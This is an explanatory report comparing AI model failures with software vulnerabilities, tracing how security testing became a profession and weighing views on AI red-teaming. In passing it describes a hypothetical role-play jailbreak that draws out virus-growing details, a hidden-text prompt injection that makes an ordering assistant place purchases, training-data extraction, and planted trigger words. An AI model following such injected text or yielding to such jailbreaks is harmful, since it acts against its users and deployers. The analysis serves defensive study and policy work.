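# How AI model failures differ from software vulnerabilities, and what that means for AI red-teaming as a profession

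## Software vulnerabilities and AI model failures

AI red-teaming is the deliberate search for failures in an AI model or in a product that contains one. Red-teamers try to get a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon, reveal private data or follow instructions its owner never gave, so that the company responsible learns of the problem before someone malicious does. The field is young and takes much of its vocabulary from computer security, where people who once broke into systems as a hobby now do it for pay and with permission. That profession has certificates, codes of conduct and, in a few countries, chartered status. Some observers expect AI red-teaming to develop the same way, but others think the comparison soon fails because a flaw in an AI model is different in kind from a flaw in a program.

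### What counts as a vulnerability

Security specialists define vulnerabilities broadly. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that handles reports of software flaws, defines a vulnerability as a set of "conditions or behaviors" that allows someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". The policy is whatever the system's owner has decided about who may do what, such as that only the account holder may read the mail or only an administrator may install programs. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) adopts this wording and points out how broad it is. A vulnerability can come from a programmer's mistake, a design decision, a clash between two systems or a careless setting. If an administrator lets every user overwrite the system's own programs, the machine is vulnerable even if its code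 has no mistakes.

An owner can fix a flaw or mitigate it, and most organisations use both approaches. A fix removes the cause, usually by changing the software with a patch and occasionally by retiring the system. A mitigation leaves the cause in place but makes the flaw harder to exploit or less harmful, for instance by filtering incoming traffic or disconnecting the vulnerable machine from the rest of the network.

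The field tracks vulnerabilities with two catalogues, both run by MITRE, an American non-profit. A CVE identifier (for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) names one vulnerability in one product. A CWE entry (for Common Weakness Enumeration) names a type of weakness, such as the buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it; thousands of CVE identifiers can be examples of a single CWE entry. MITRE issued the first CVE identifiers in 1999, and by August 2020 the list held about 140,000. Spring and colleagues conclude that these identifiers drive the field's daily work more than the vulnerabilities do. Scanning tools identify which version of a program a server runs and look up the CVE identifiers attached to that version. The US government's vulnerability database includes only flaws that have a CVE identifier, so a federal rule to patch "all known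 vulnerabilities" in effect covers only those flaws.

### One vulnerability from discovery to installation

Two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, show the usual course of events and several ways it can go wrong. The PHP project patched the pair, which the press called PHP2Shell, on 21 October 2026. Both could let an attacker run programs on a server without logging in. Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*, gives their severity rating as 9.2 out of 10.

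The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes a specific mechanism for each of two flaws. The out-of-memory flaw involved PHP's cap on the memory that a single web request may use. If a request hit the cap at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-built internal data behind and later treat it as sound, which corrupted the memory. In the stale-state flaw, a fatal error could leave PHP pointing at memory that had belonged to an earlier request, and a later request could then use it.

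The out-of-memory flaw in PHP took two years to discover. In 2024 the security firm Quarkslab audited PHP, and a developer fixing one of the problems it found noticed the first signs of the flaw. Nobody could turn it into a working attack at the time. The security team drafted several competing fixes, but each had a drawback. One would have broken older programs, and another would have created a new way to crash servers. The team decided by consensus and could not agree, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation calls this delay a structural failure. On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day.

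Such reports arrive through a private form. Daubois (2026) explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that a team member reads each one, tries to reproduce the problem on ordinary builds of PHP, and checks it against a written policy on what counts as a vulnerability. The team handles reports fastest when they include the smallest script that triggers the fault, the PHP version, the operating system and a plain account of what an attacker would gain. Between July and mid-October 2026, the team published 15 CVE identifiers and closed 106 reports that it could not reproduce, that duplicated others or that did not describe a vulnerability. PHP's developers have had the right to assign their own CVE identifiers since 2019. The out-of-memory flaw became CVE-2026-109618 and the stale-state flaw CVE-2026-109619.

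Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it before making it public. Here it also meant giving the largest web hosts the fixes before everyone else, and everyone involved was supposed to keep quiet until the release. The plan nearly worked, but on 20 October, two days before the planned release, the two CVE identifiers began to circulate online. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) recounts that the project brought the release forward and some site owners took their sites down as a precaution. Amazon had recorded an attempted attack even before the leak, four days before the patches came out. In *PHP had a rough week for security*, Whittaker (2026) still judges that the embargo "largely held". That is a generous assessment, though the large hosts did get a head start and no wave of mass break-ins immediately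 followed.

A patch protects only the machines it is installed on. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day finding out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the update and how to tell that it had installed. WordPress, whose publishing software runs on PHP, could only urge site owners to act. PHP 8.1 and older versions have no official fix, according to Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the PHP project released further patches a month later, including one for an incomplete fix of PHP2Shell.

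The extent of the damage is less clear. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* fits Whittaker's account, while Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, wrote of an exploit that "ravages servers". WatchTowr, a firm that observed the attempts, did not establish how many organisations the attackers had compromised. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security world had overreacted. But nobody disputed what the flaws were or which versions of PHP had them.

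### How a language model produces its output

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a comparatively short program that does arithmetic with them. The program takes in some text and computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A 300-word answer takes several hundred draws.

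The step from scores to probabilities is a short formula. If token i has the score sᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T),

where the sum runs over all possible tokens and T, the "temperature", is a setting that whoever runs the model can choose. Suppose only three tokens are in the running, with scores of 4, 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%. At a temperature of 0.5 the leading token rises to 98%. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed in the light of those before it. So one question has a great many possible answers, some likely and some very unlikely, and a model that refuses a request today may grant it tomorrow. Turning the temperature down towards zero removes most of the chance, since the program then always picks the leading token. It does not stop a small change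 in the wording of the question from changing the scores.

A training program, rather than a person, sets a model's parameters, starting from random values. The program runs text through the model, compares the model's predictions with the token that came next, and adjusts every parameter slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this an enormous number of times. In further rounds, the developer rewards the kinds of answers it wants, including refusals of dangerous requests. The developer chooses the text and the rewards but does not decide what any single parameter represents.

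This is why no line of code corresponds to a given failure. PHP's developers could point to the code that mishandled its memory limit. When a model explains how to make a poison, the program correctly performs the same arithmetic operations as it does for a soup recipe. The explanation comes from billions of parameters acting together, many of which also help produce the soup recipe. *Securing AI*, an early paper from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that because data rather than a programmer's logic shapes these models, their flaws are often hard to identify precisely yet easy to exploit.

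A model failure is an output or action of an AI model that its developer or deployer meant to prevent, whether or not an attacker caused it. The developer trains the model, and the deployer builds it into a product or service. A chatbot that helps a poisoner has failed, and so has one that gives an honest patient the wrong dose. People who set out to cause a failure usually use a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse.

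### An invented failure at the same stages

In a hypothetical case, a developer has trained a chat model to refuse questions about growing dangerous viruses, and a laboratory supplier has built the model into its ordering assistant. A tester asks the assistant for a scene from a play in which two retired technicians reminisce about their work. In three of twenty attempts, one of the technicians describes in some detail how to grow a virus.

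The model failure differs from the PHP vulnerability as soon as it is discovered. Calif's researcher could prove the PHP attack worked by running a program on a server. The tester has seventeen harmless scenes and three alarming ones, and cannot tell whether the method in those three would work. A virologist could tell, but the tester may not know one.

The report is also awkward to write. The tester can send the prompt, the model version and its settings, much as the PHP team asks for a script and a version number. But if the failure occurs 15% of the time, a recipient who tries the prompt ten times has about a one in five chance of never seeing it, and the PHP team closes reports it cannot reproduce. It is also unclear who should receive the report, because the supplier's name is on the product but the developer holds the model's parameters. PHP has a written policy on what counts as a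 vulnerability, but these two companies may well disagree over whether a scene in a play breaks a rule about laboratory advice.

Spring and colleagues' paper is a thought experiment about whether a failure like this one could have a CVE identifier. The rules are permissive, since the CVE programme requires that an issue count as a vulnerability if the product's owner regards it as one. The difficulty is deciding what the identifier would cover, because the model might produce the same description if the tester replaced the technicians with two schoolteachers. The identifier could cover one prompt, every prompt that hides a request in a story, or the model itself. It is easier to imagine a general category, like those in CWE. Scanning for known flaws would also be harder. The owner of a web server can look them up by version number, but CSET's researchers think that defenders of machine-learning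 systems may have to try the exploit to find out whether it works, because companies often adapt one base model to different users and a flaw in one copy may be missing from another.

When the developer tries to patch the failure, it has no faulty line of code to delete. It can train the model on more scenes of this kind to make a refusal more likely, or add a filter that blocks dangerous answers, which is by definition a mitigation. The extra training counts as a fix only if it removed the cause rather than making one route to the failure less likely, and the developer cannot determine that by reading the parameters.

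Coordinated disclosure assumes that a flaw can be kept private until a fix is ready. With AI model failures, it is hard to say when that is, and the exploit is a paragraph of ordinary English that anyone could type. The CSET paper recommends that disclosures of AI failures focus on mitigations and go to users and their security teams, whereas current disclosures go mainly to the vendor.

Installation is the only stage that can go better for an AI model than it did for PHP. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can replace the old version for every customer at once, and nobody has to spend a day checking whether the update was installed. This isn't possible with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. People can keep using their copies of the old version for as long as they like, as some do with PHP 8.1.

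### The model and the software around it

Some failures in an AI product come from ordinary software vulnerabilities rather than from the model, because the product also contains web servers, databases, login pages and libraries. TensorFlow, a widely used machine learning library, had a buffer overflow (CVE-2018-10055), and Spring and colleagues remark that the existing system can handle such flaws without trouble. If the laboratory supplier's assistant showed one customer another customer's orders because a programmer had left out a check, the supplier could fix the problem by adding the check.

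Prompt injection has features of both a software vulnerability and a model failure. It occurs when a model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. Suppose the assistant reads a manufacturer's web page on which somebody has hidden the sentence "order fifty of these", and then places the order. The model failed because it treated the hidden text as its user's request, an error that is hard to rule out because instructions and information reach it as one stream of text. But the order went through only because the supplier had let the assistant buy things without asking. The supplier could limit the harm by requiring a person to confirm each purchase, but the model would be just as likely to follow hidden instructions. A tester who reports only "prompt injection" therefore hasn't identified what to change.

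### Two kinds of red-teaming

A CSET article on the history of the term "red-teaming" traces its popularity in the United States to Cold War military simulations, in which planners marked the enemy team in red and the home team in blue. Security firms later adopted both terms. In cyber red-teaming, specialists imitate a realistic attacker against an organisation's systems, with its agreement, to help improve its defences, while a blue team tries to keep them out. The red team tries to reach a target, such as the payroll database, by any route a real intruder might take. The organisation learns whether the attack would have succeeded and whether its own staff would have noticed.

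AI researchers then borrowed the name from security and broadened its meaning. AI red-teaming looks for all kinds of failures in a model or system, including harmful outputs as well as security breaches, and often involves no intruder. At the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023, thousands of people signed up to test eight language models in a competition co-hosted by the White House. One task was to make a model confidently give a wrong answer to a mathematics problem. Another, which was more like a break-in, was to make it reveal a made-up credit card number. Testers worked almost entirely by typing prompts.

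CSET's article reports the objection that such prompting is more like stress-testing a program than imitating an attacker. It adds that a definition confined to prompts leaves out models that don't use language and attacks on the AI system as software: stealing the model, tampering with its training data, or planting a trigger word that changes its behaviour. Google and NVIDIA already included attacks beyond prompting in what they called AI red-teaming. Outsiders therefore learn rather little from a company's statement that it has red-teamed a model until the company explains what its testers tried. The loose use of the term also affects predictions about the occupation, because a tester who hunts for stolen credentials in an AI product is doing security work, while the work of one who checks virology answers is much less similar to it.

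Some people doubt that AI red-teaming will develop the way security testing did, and they make four claims about model failures. First, model failures are probabilistic, so the same input may cause a failure on one run but not the next. Second, they are hard to patch, because nobody can remove the cause the way a programmer removes a faulty line of code. Third, judging how serious they are takes experts such as virologists and chemists, who have knowledge that security testers lack. Fourth, only the developer can repair the model, so anyone else who finds a failure depends on the developer's willingness to act.

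## How security testing became an occupation, and what makes an occupation a profession

Security testing, the occupation that AI red-teamers might copy, is fairly young. The US military and other organisations have used "red teams" to break into computers since at least the mid-1960s, as Slayton notes in *The Paradoxical Authority of the Certified Ethical Hacker* (2017). But many of the people who turned this work into an ordinary job started out as hobbyists, and software companies called them a menace for much of the 1990s.

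### How hackers became security researchers

Goerzen and Coleman, in *Wearing Many Hats* (2022), used dozens of interviews and archival records to explain how the hackers of the 1990s became employable. They attribute this to hackers winning acceptance for publishing vulnerabilities openly and changing how the public saw them. Shostack, who was present for much of this history, vouches for their account in a blog post of the same name.

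In the 1980s, hackers swapped break-in techniques on dial-in bulletin boards, and some joined secret groups. After a wave of arrests, some hackers began telling software companies about the flaws they found. According to Goerzen and Coleman's *Hacking Security*, companies often called these flaws "theoretical" and told their customers that the hackers were the only danger.

Hackers who wanted a better answer published what they knew. Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a public mailing list for vulnerabilities, in November 1993. CERT/CC then reviewed reports itself and issued advisories that could be too vague to act on. Nobody reviewed Bugtraq posts for the first year and a half, so administrators could read the whole method and try it on their own machines. Goerzen and Coleman, in *From subversives to CEOs*, found people with NASA and MITRE addresses writing to the list alongside hackers. Critics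 said that the list helped attackers and that using publicity to pressure companies amounted to extortion.

Microsoft became the main target. In March 1997 Jeremy Allison, a free software developer, released pwdump, a program that let anyone with administrator access copy the scrambled passwords stored on a Windows NT machine. Microsoft, which was marketing NT as the secure alternative to Unix, denied that pwdump exposed a flaw. It said the episode only showed the importance of protecting administrator accounts, but most of the security community disagreed. So people in security also argued over what counted as a vulnerability. That summer Microsoft employees met three critics over dinner in Las Vegas. One critic called the dinner a good first effort, while Peiter "Mudge" Zatko, of the Boston hacker group L0pht, nearly walked out.

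The L0pht's slogan was to "make the theoretical practical", and the group released a tool that recovered Windows passwords. Another group, the Cult of the Dead Cow, released Back Orifice, which let even people with little technical skill take over a Windows computer remotely. Both groups courted journalists. Other hackers dropped their pseudonyms to take credit for their work. A new vocabulary also helped: a "white hat" probed systems to secure them, a "black hat" broke in for malicious ends, and a "grey hat" was somewhere in between.

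In 2000 the hacker group L0pht merged with a security firm, @stake. In 2002 Bill Gates declared security Microsoft's highest priority, and the company began hiring hackers. One of them, Window Snyder, started a conference where outside hackers could talk to Microsoft's staff. Hackers and vendors together worked out the rules of coordinated disclosure, which allowed the finder of a flaw to publish it if the vendor neglected it.

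In the early 2000s, hackers in an "anti-security" movement argued that only the underground should know about exploits, and some of them broke into white hats' computers to make the point. Goerzen and Coleman have some sympathy with these hackers, because they think hackers who joined companies became less willing to challenge those companies.

### What the hackers relied on

The campaign worked partly because nobody had to trust the people running it, who used pseudonyms and in some cases had criminal records. An administrator who doubted the report about Windows NT could run pwdump and look at the list of passwords. Vendors also found it harder to use their favourite defence, that a flaw was theoretical, once any customer could reproduce the attack.

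Microsoft was also a good target for shaming because it wrote the software, could change it, and had told customers it was secure. Even so, almost five years passed between pwdump and Gates's declaration. If a vendor has no reputation to protect or cannot repair a flaw, publishing it mainly helps attackers, which critics of Bugtraq feared would happen in every case.

Hackers needed paying clients as well as a reputation for skill, and they were lucky in their timing. The dotcom boom, the Y2K scare and then the attacks of 11 September 2001 brought in money from companies and governments. Goerzen and Coleman doubt that anyone would have treated hackers as credible experts then without the work hackers had done in the 1990s.

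The customers came from far beyond the software industry. A bank that runs Windows can't rewrite it, but it can install patches, change careless settings and close unused accounts. It therefore has a reason to pay for a test of its own network even if Microsoft has already tested Windows. Other banks have the same reason, which multiplies the demand for testers. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* (2026) counted 2,603 security firms in the UK, with revenue of £14.7 billion and the equivalent of 69,600 full-time staff. Those totals cover all security products and services, of which testing is only a part.

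The same history left testers with a rather narrow idea of their subject. Goerzen and Coleman's *Hacking Security* discusses a 2019 speech in which Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, drew a triangle for an audience of security researchers. The small tip was information security, the field they had dedicated their lives to. The wide base was "abuse", which Stamos defined as "the technically correct use of the products we build, to cause harm". This includes harassment and disinformation, and arguably asking a chatbot for a poison recipe. Stamos thought that security specialists, himself included, were poorly prepared to deal with abuse.

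### Certificates from auditors and entrepreneurs

Slayton found that the main certificates came from people other than the early testers. In the mid-1980s William Murray, a leader in a society of computer auditors, suggested a security certification modeled on the Certified Public Accountant. He wanted to separate professionals from the amateur culture of hackers. In 1989 the auditors and several computing societies founded a consortium, (ISC)², which launched the Certified Information Systems Security Professional (CISSP) exam in 1994. The exam drew on 17 subjects, from cryptography to law, and successful candidates had to swear to a code of ethics.

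Employers valued the oath as well as the exam because it offered some assurance about the character of people with dangerous skills. It could also reassure them about business sense. One naval cryptologist who retired in 1995 after twenty years' service found that companies still wanted proof of an ability to handle commercial problems.

The Certified Ethical Hacker credential, on sale by 2003, had a more commercial origin. A training company called Intense School developed one version with help from hackers who had military experience, and the EC-Council certified courses and exams that other companies ran. Students attended residential boot camps. The organisers aimed the credential mainly at any professional who might benefit from thinking like a hacker, and secondarily at full-time testers. By 2007 courses ran in more than 60 countries.

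Many hackers were unimpressed. Zatko said that a certificate might help an employer weed out applicants, but that the courses taught old and rudimentary techniques. The market was also crowded. In October 2003 a trade magazine counted 56 vendor-neutral security certifications and another 20 vendor-specific ones. Slayton concludes that entrepreneurs had found a profitable niche but had not made ethical hacking a profession. No US government agency gave the credential anything like the American Medical Association's power over who may practise.

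### When an occupation is ready

By 2013 the US government was wondering whether to push matters further, and a committee of the National Research Council considered the question. Its answer appears in the National Academies' *Conclusions, Recommendation, and Criteria for Professionalization of Cybersecurity*. The committee lists six mechanisms that usually go with professional status:

1. a test of knowledge or performance
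2. a course of study in the intellectual basis of the work
3. a sustained period of practice under a mentor
4. continuing education
5. a licence from a formal authority
6. ethical standards that someone enforces.

A field with all six would almost certainly count as a profession, in the committee's view, but a field can count with fewer.

Credentials differ in how much control they give. *Approaches to Professionalization*, a chapter of the same National Academies report, explains that a certificate usually records that someone passed an exam after a course, and that it cannot be revoked. A certification comes from an authorised body, expires unless renewed, and can be withdrawn for misconduct. A licence gives more control because the government forbids people to practise without one.

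The committee thought it too early to license security workers in general, and compared them with civil engineers. A licensed engineer who approves a bridge can say with some certainty that it will stand under stated conditions, but nobody has equivalent knowledge about software security. Security workers, unlike civil engineers, also face opponents who look for whatever the last test missed.

For any particular occupation, the committee recommends professionalization only if two criteria hold and the benefits exceed the costs.

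- **The occupation has well-defined characteristics.** Its knowledge and skills are stable enough for members to judge one another by a common standard, though they need not stand still. Its roles and responsibilities are stable, with boundaries that separate it from other occupations. It has a career ladder tied to the professional mechanisms, and its members agree on ethical standards. An occupation may lack some of these and still qualify, but the more it has, the readier it is.
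- **Credible evidence shows that the workforce is deficient.** People in the occupation may lack skill, outsiders may doubt their legitimacy, or nobody may hold them accountable. Supporters of professionalization should identify each deficiency separately and make a compelling case that the proposed mechanism would remedy it.

The demand for evidence matters because members of an occupation have selfish reasons to want exams and licences. The committee acknowledges that some professions have tried to gain a monopoly, or at least to limit the number of competitors. A shortage of good workers does not justify a new exam if the exam would make the shortage worse.

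The committee says professionalization can attract people by making a career visible. It can also keep newcomers out through the cost and time of qualifying, and drive away people already doing the job who do not meet a new requirement. This was a particular concern in security because some of its best workers had taught themselves. An employer who relied heavily on certificates might reject such people and be more confident in the remaining candidates than the exam could justify.

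Standards can also go out of date. The committee uses "obsolescence" to mean that the tested knowledge is stale by the time everyone has agreed on the test, and "ossification" to mean that people stop learning once they have passed it. It suggests testing fundamental concepts, dividing the field into narrow specialisms, updating exams quickly and making people requalify. These measures help, though more frequent exams also make it harder to stay in the occupation.

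The committee refused to treat cybersecurity as one profession because the field includes too many kinds of work. It found a compelling and widely accepted case at the time for professionalizing only one specialism, digital forensics for use in court. Forensic examiners recover evidence from computers and phones. Law and procedure define what they may do, their expertise is fairly narrow, and certification, renewed regularly as accepted techniques change, was clearly the right mechanism.

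Even there, employers disagreed about certification. One federal organisation wanted all its examiners certified so that courts would believe them. Another discouraged certification, because a capable examiner who happened to fail the exam might have to explain the failure to a hostile lawyer. Both policies reflect pressure from the courts, which have to decide whether to rely on an examiner's word and whose rules about evidence are stable enough to base an exam on. A company that buys a penetration test, in which testers try to break into its systems by agreement, puts no comparable pressure on the testers.

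### Diagnosis, inference and treatment

The committee's list describes what professions usually have, but it does not explain why one group rather than another ends up in charge of a problem. In *The System of Professions* (1988), the sociologist Abbott starts from the work itself and divides it into diagnosis, inference and treatment. Diagnosis sorts a client's problem into a category the profession recognises. Treatment is the action the profession prescribes. Inference is the reasoning that connects diagnosis to treatment when the category alone does not determine the treatment.

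A penetration tester might notice that a company's login page responds strangely to certain characters and diagnose a known type of weakness. The tester then has to infer what an intruder could reach through it on this network, and whether it matters more than the other twenty findings. The treatment is usually a recommendation, which the company's own programmers carry out. Security testers have therefore built their occupation mostly on diagnosis and inference, which works well enough as long as someone who can carry out the treatment is willing to listen.

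Abbott argues that inference, the reasoning that connects a diagnosis to a treatment, helps protect an occupation from competitors. If every diagnosis led to an obvious treatment, an employer could give the work to a cheaper employee or a machine. Scanning tools have already taken over part of security testing in this way.

Abbott uses "jurisdiction" to mean an occupation's accepted claim to handle a kind of problem. Occupations compete for jurisdiction, so the history of one is hard to understand without the history of its neighbours. Social workers and psychiatrists, for instance, fought over who should treat mentally ill patients. An occupation has to establish its claim in law, with the public and among the people it works alongside, and it may succeed in only some of these. As a result, competing occupations may share a jurisdiction, or the weaker one may work under the stronger one's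 direction.

For Abbott, abstract knowledge decides these contests. Understanding Society's *The professions as an object of study* quotes the central passage, in which he observes that beauticians can obtain licences and estate agents can write codes of ethics, but "only a knowledge system governed by abstractions can redefine its problems and tasks". Medicine had such a system, and doctors used it to take over alcoholism, obesity and hyperactivity in children, which had not always counted as medical.

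Abbott would therefore give less weight than the committee to licences and codes of conduct. An occupation could adopt all six mechanisms and still lose its work to another occupation with better ideas. Security specialists have useful abstractions, including the security policy, the catalogue of weaknesses and the model of what an attacker wants. CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability is broad enough to cover many AI model failures. In Abbott's terms, that breadth gives security specialists a basis for claiming these failures as their work, but others would accept the claim only if they also believed that the specialists could diagnose them.

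### How far security has come

The UK has gone further than most countries in professionalising cybersecurity. In 2022, the UK Cyber Security Council gained a royal charter, a grant from the Crown that lets it award chartered status, according to The Cyber Scheme's *Establishing Chartership in the cyber security industry*. The Cyber Scheme is one of four organisations that assess candidates for the Council. According to ITPro's *Why does cybersecurity still struggle with professionalization?*, only Ghana and Singapore have equivalent schemes, and Ghana makes accreditation compulsory for people who work in security.

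The Council awards four titles: Associate, Practitioner, Principal and Chartered. The Associate title opened to general applicants in April 2026 and is for people seeking or starting their first security job. Candidates show competence in five areas, and can do so through degrees, apprenticeships, short courses, self-directed study or experience in other careers. *UK cyber council launches title for first-time entrants* (Salivio, 2026) reports that people on the register must complete 75 hours of further training every three years. By March 2025, the Council had fully launched titles for six specialisms, including security testing.

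The register has grown quickly but still covers only around 0.7% of the UK security workforce. Its first cohort had just over 100 people, according to National Technology News' *Cyber Security Council welcomes first cohort of chartered professionals*. The UK Cyber Security Council's *Trustee Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 March 2025* (2025) gives 386 additions for that year, up from 231 the year before. The total had passed 1,000 by April 2026. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025* (2025) puts the workforce at about 143,000, based on 2024 data.

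Registration also depends heavily on public money. A government grant supplied most of the Council's income of £1.51 million in 2024–25, while professional titles brought in £223,490, or about 15%. Government funds helped 306 people pay for registration. The trustees expected to meet the Council's bills for at least another year, but warned of "material uncertainty" over whether its commercial income would grow as forecast. They would like registration to become compulsory for everyone in the field, though many employers evidently do without it now.

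The titles matter most where the government is the customer. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) runs a scheme called CHECK for firms that test public-sector systems and critical national infrastructure. Under the NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024), a team leader must hold at least the Principal title in security testing, and a team member must hold at least the Practitioner title. Both need security clearance. The Cyber Scheme's *Transition of CTL and CTM qualifications* gives deadlines of March 2025 for leaders and March 2026 for members. After these dates, anyone without the required title cannot work under CHECK until they obtain it. According to the industry body CREST, leaders and members must also hold a current technical certificate.

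CHECK also sets rules for how firms carry out tests. The firm and the customer first agree which systems the team will test and which threats it will consider. If the customer asks for a test that the firm knows will not help, the firm must explain why and suggest an alternative. If the customer goes ahead anyway, the firm must record its advice in the report. Testers must cover all the obvious potential vulnerabilities within the agreed scope, and the report must include a summary for non-technical readers. In November 2026 the NCSC launched a scheme to provide similar official assurance for cyber red-teaming, in which firms simulate realistic attacks on critical organisations.

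For people on CHECK teams, the titles already work much like a licence. The Cyber Scheme (2026) tried to extend that effect in January by asking Parliament to mention the Council's titles in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with wording that would oblige regulated organisations to "have regard to" them. That would be much weaker than a ban on unregistered workers. *A new cyber profession for government* (Dakin, 2026) describes how cyber security, previously a specialism within the civil service's security profession, became a separate profession with roles matched to the Council's titles. The change gives civil servants a career ladder but does not restrict what anyone outside government may do.

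Employers interviewed for the labour market study said that the Council's standards gave workers a clear route for advancement and offered some reassurance about candidates. They also worried that the standards duplicated existing qualifications and pushed people to specialise too early, which is close to the committee's earlier warning about rigid credentials. Yet buyers of security services do need some signal of quality. Among businesses that outsource security work, 23% told the same researchers that they lacked confidence in judging whether a provider was good value, as did 40% of charities.

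British security testers now have exams, continuing education, a code of ethics and something close to a licence for certain government work. They have no single required course of study, and most people in the wider field remain unregistered. Bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for each flaw they report, operate almost entirely outside the register. Ellis and Stevens, in *Bounty Everything* (2022), warn that badly designed programmes can depend on "a global pool of insecure workers" to find the bugs in hastily released software. Those workers do some of the same diagnosis as chartered testers but earn nothing unless they find a flaw.

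## Three views on whether AI red-teaming should follow security

Security testers spent decades developing rules for tests, disclosure procedures and exams. AI red-teamers could save time by adopting these, but whether they should depends on how much the two jobs have in common. Some specialists regard AI red-teaming as a branch of cyber red-teaming. Others think AI flaws need their own institutions. A third group holds that the real defects are in the software around the models, and that most of what people report about models is not a vulnerability.

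### AI red-teaming as a branch of security

One view is that AI red-teaming should merge with cyber red-teaming, because real attackers take the weakest route into a system, whether or not it runs through the model. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument and calls AI red-teaming a "domain-specific evolution" of cyber red-teaming. Suppose someone wants free supplies from the laboratory supplier described earlier. They might talk the ordering assistant into a fake discount, steal an employee's password, or alter the price list that the assistant reads. To find all three routes, testers would need to prompt the model and also examine the systems around it.

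Two separate teams might still miss something, since components that are safe on their own can be dangerous in combination. Engineers can also build a secure system from insecure components if they put the right controls around them. Sinha and colleagues therefore want testers to judge the whole product.

They also argue from precedent. Cyber red-teamers had to learn new technology when companies adopted the internet, moved their systems to cloud servers and connected everyday devices to networks, and each time they kept their basic method and added techniques. For self-driving cars, for example, security researchers developed simulators to test whether an attack on the cars' communications could cause collisions.

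Security also has working habits that AI red-teamers mostly lack. Before a test, a cyber red team and its client agree on rules of engagement, which cover what the team may attack, what it must leave alone, when it may publish its findings and how the client will protect it from legal trouble. The team also describes a particular attacker's goals, resources and usual methods in a threat model, which it uses to decide which attacks to try first. Free collections such as Kali Linux and Metasploit supply the tools, while most free AI red-teaming tools are research code that their creators often do not maintain.

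Threat models would change some AI research considerably. Sinha and colleagues repeat the criticism that jailbreak researchers chase small gains in the success rate without asking whether an attacker could find the same text through a web search. If an attacker could, a jailbreak that works 80% of the time is hardly more dangerous than one that works 20% of the time.

Poor coordination is another complaint. Researchers found a way to make ChatGPT reproduce text from its training data and told OpenAI, which patched the problem. Google later released models with the same vulnerability. Sinha and colleagues think better coordination might have prevented this, but Google's own researchers had helped find the flaw, so the company already had warning of it.

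They expect security teams to change their methods to test AI systems. Teams would have to repeat tests under varied conditions and look for rare failures that nobody predicted. They would need to consult virologists or chemists about weapons, and psychologists about harm to users' mental health. Testers who read disturbing outputs all day would need protection and support. Teams would have to report an unpatchable flaw as a class, like a CWE entry, and each specific form of it as a separate vulnerability. Sinha and colleagues add that security teams already deal with a few unpatchable flaws, such as Spectre in computer processors and the insecure protocol that routes internet traffic.

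In *AI Red Teaming*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) similarly places AI red-teaming within software testing, which has more than four decades of practice, and advises AI evaluators to "avoid reinventing the wheel".

The argument from attackers is convincing for break-ins, but many model failures involve no attacker. A threat model will not help testers discover that a chatbot gives honest patients the wrong dose. Sinha and colleagues do list harms to users among the risks a team should consider, but their reply to people who think AI and software differ in kind is mainly about what adversaries do. The precedents have a similar limit. After a bank moved its records to the cloud, its testers were still looking for intruders, only in a new place. Much AI red-teaming is closer to what Stamos called abuse, which he thought security specialists were poorly prepared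 to handle.

### A comparison of 168 papers

The evidence that the two fields have diverged comes from an earlier review by most of the same researchers. They compared 99 papers on AI red-teaming with 69 on cyber red-teaming and recorded which stages of a test each covered. Every AI paper described an attack on an AI component, and none of the cyber papers did. None of the AI papers covered planning with the client, scanning for or analysing weaknesses, or attacking ordinary software.

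*What Can Generative AI Red Teaming Learn from Cyber Red Teaming*, a summary of the review published by the AI security company Adversa AI, gives further counts. In 93 of the 99 AI papers, the researchers used only direct prompt attacks. About 5% looked at the databases that some chatbots consult before answering, 1% looked at how developers gather training data, and none looked at the infrastructure that runs the model. Researchers reported responsible disclosure in 8 papers. Readers should treat these figures with some caution, because Adversa AI also puts the share of jailbreaking at 85%, which does not match 93 out of 99.

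Even if every count is right, the comparison describes what people publish rather than what they do at work. An academic can publish a new jailbreak far more easily than an account of a planning meeting. Companies' own red teams, some of which attack more than the prompt, may publish nothing. The finding that every AI paper involved an attack on AI is also nearly true by definition.

The review also cannot show that a merger would help, because two occupations with different jobs would produce much the same counts as one occupation that had split by accident. Someone who checks a model's medical answers could do the job well without scanning or software exploitation, which are steps in a break-in. A better test would be to give the same AI products to mixed teams and to separate ones, and compare the failures they find.

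### Coordinated Flaw Disclosure

In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) admire security's disclosure system but think AI needs its own version. Cattell belongs to the AI Village, which organises AI events at DEF CON, and Ghosh and Kaffee work at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

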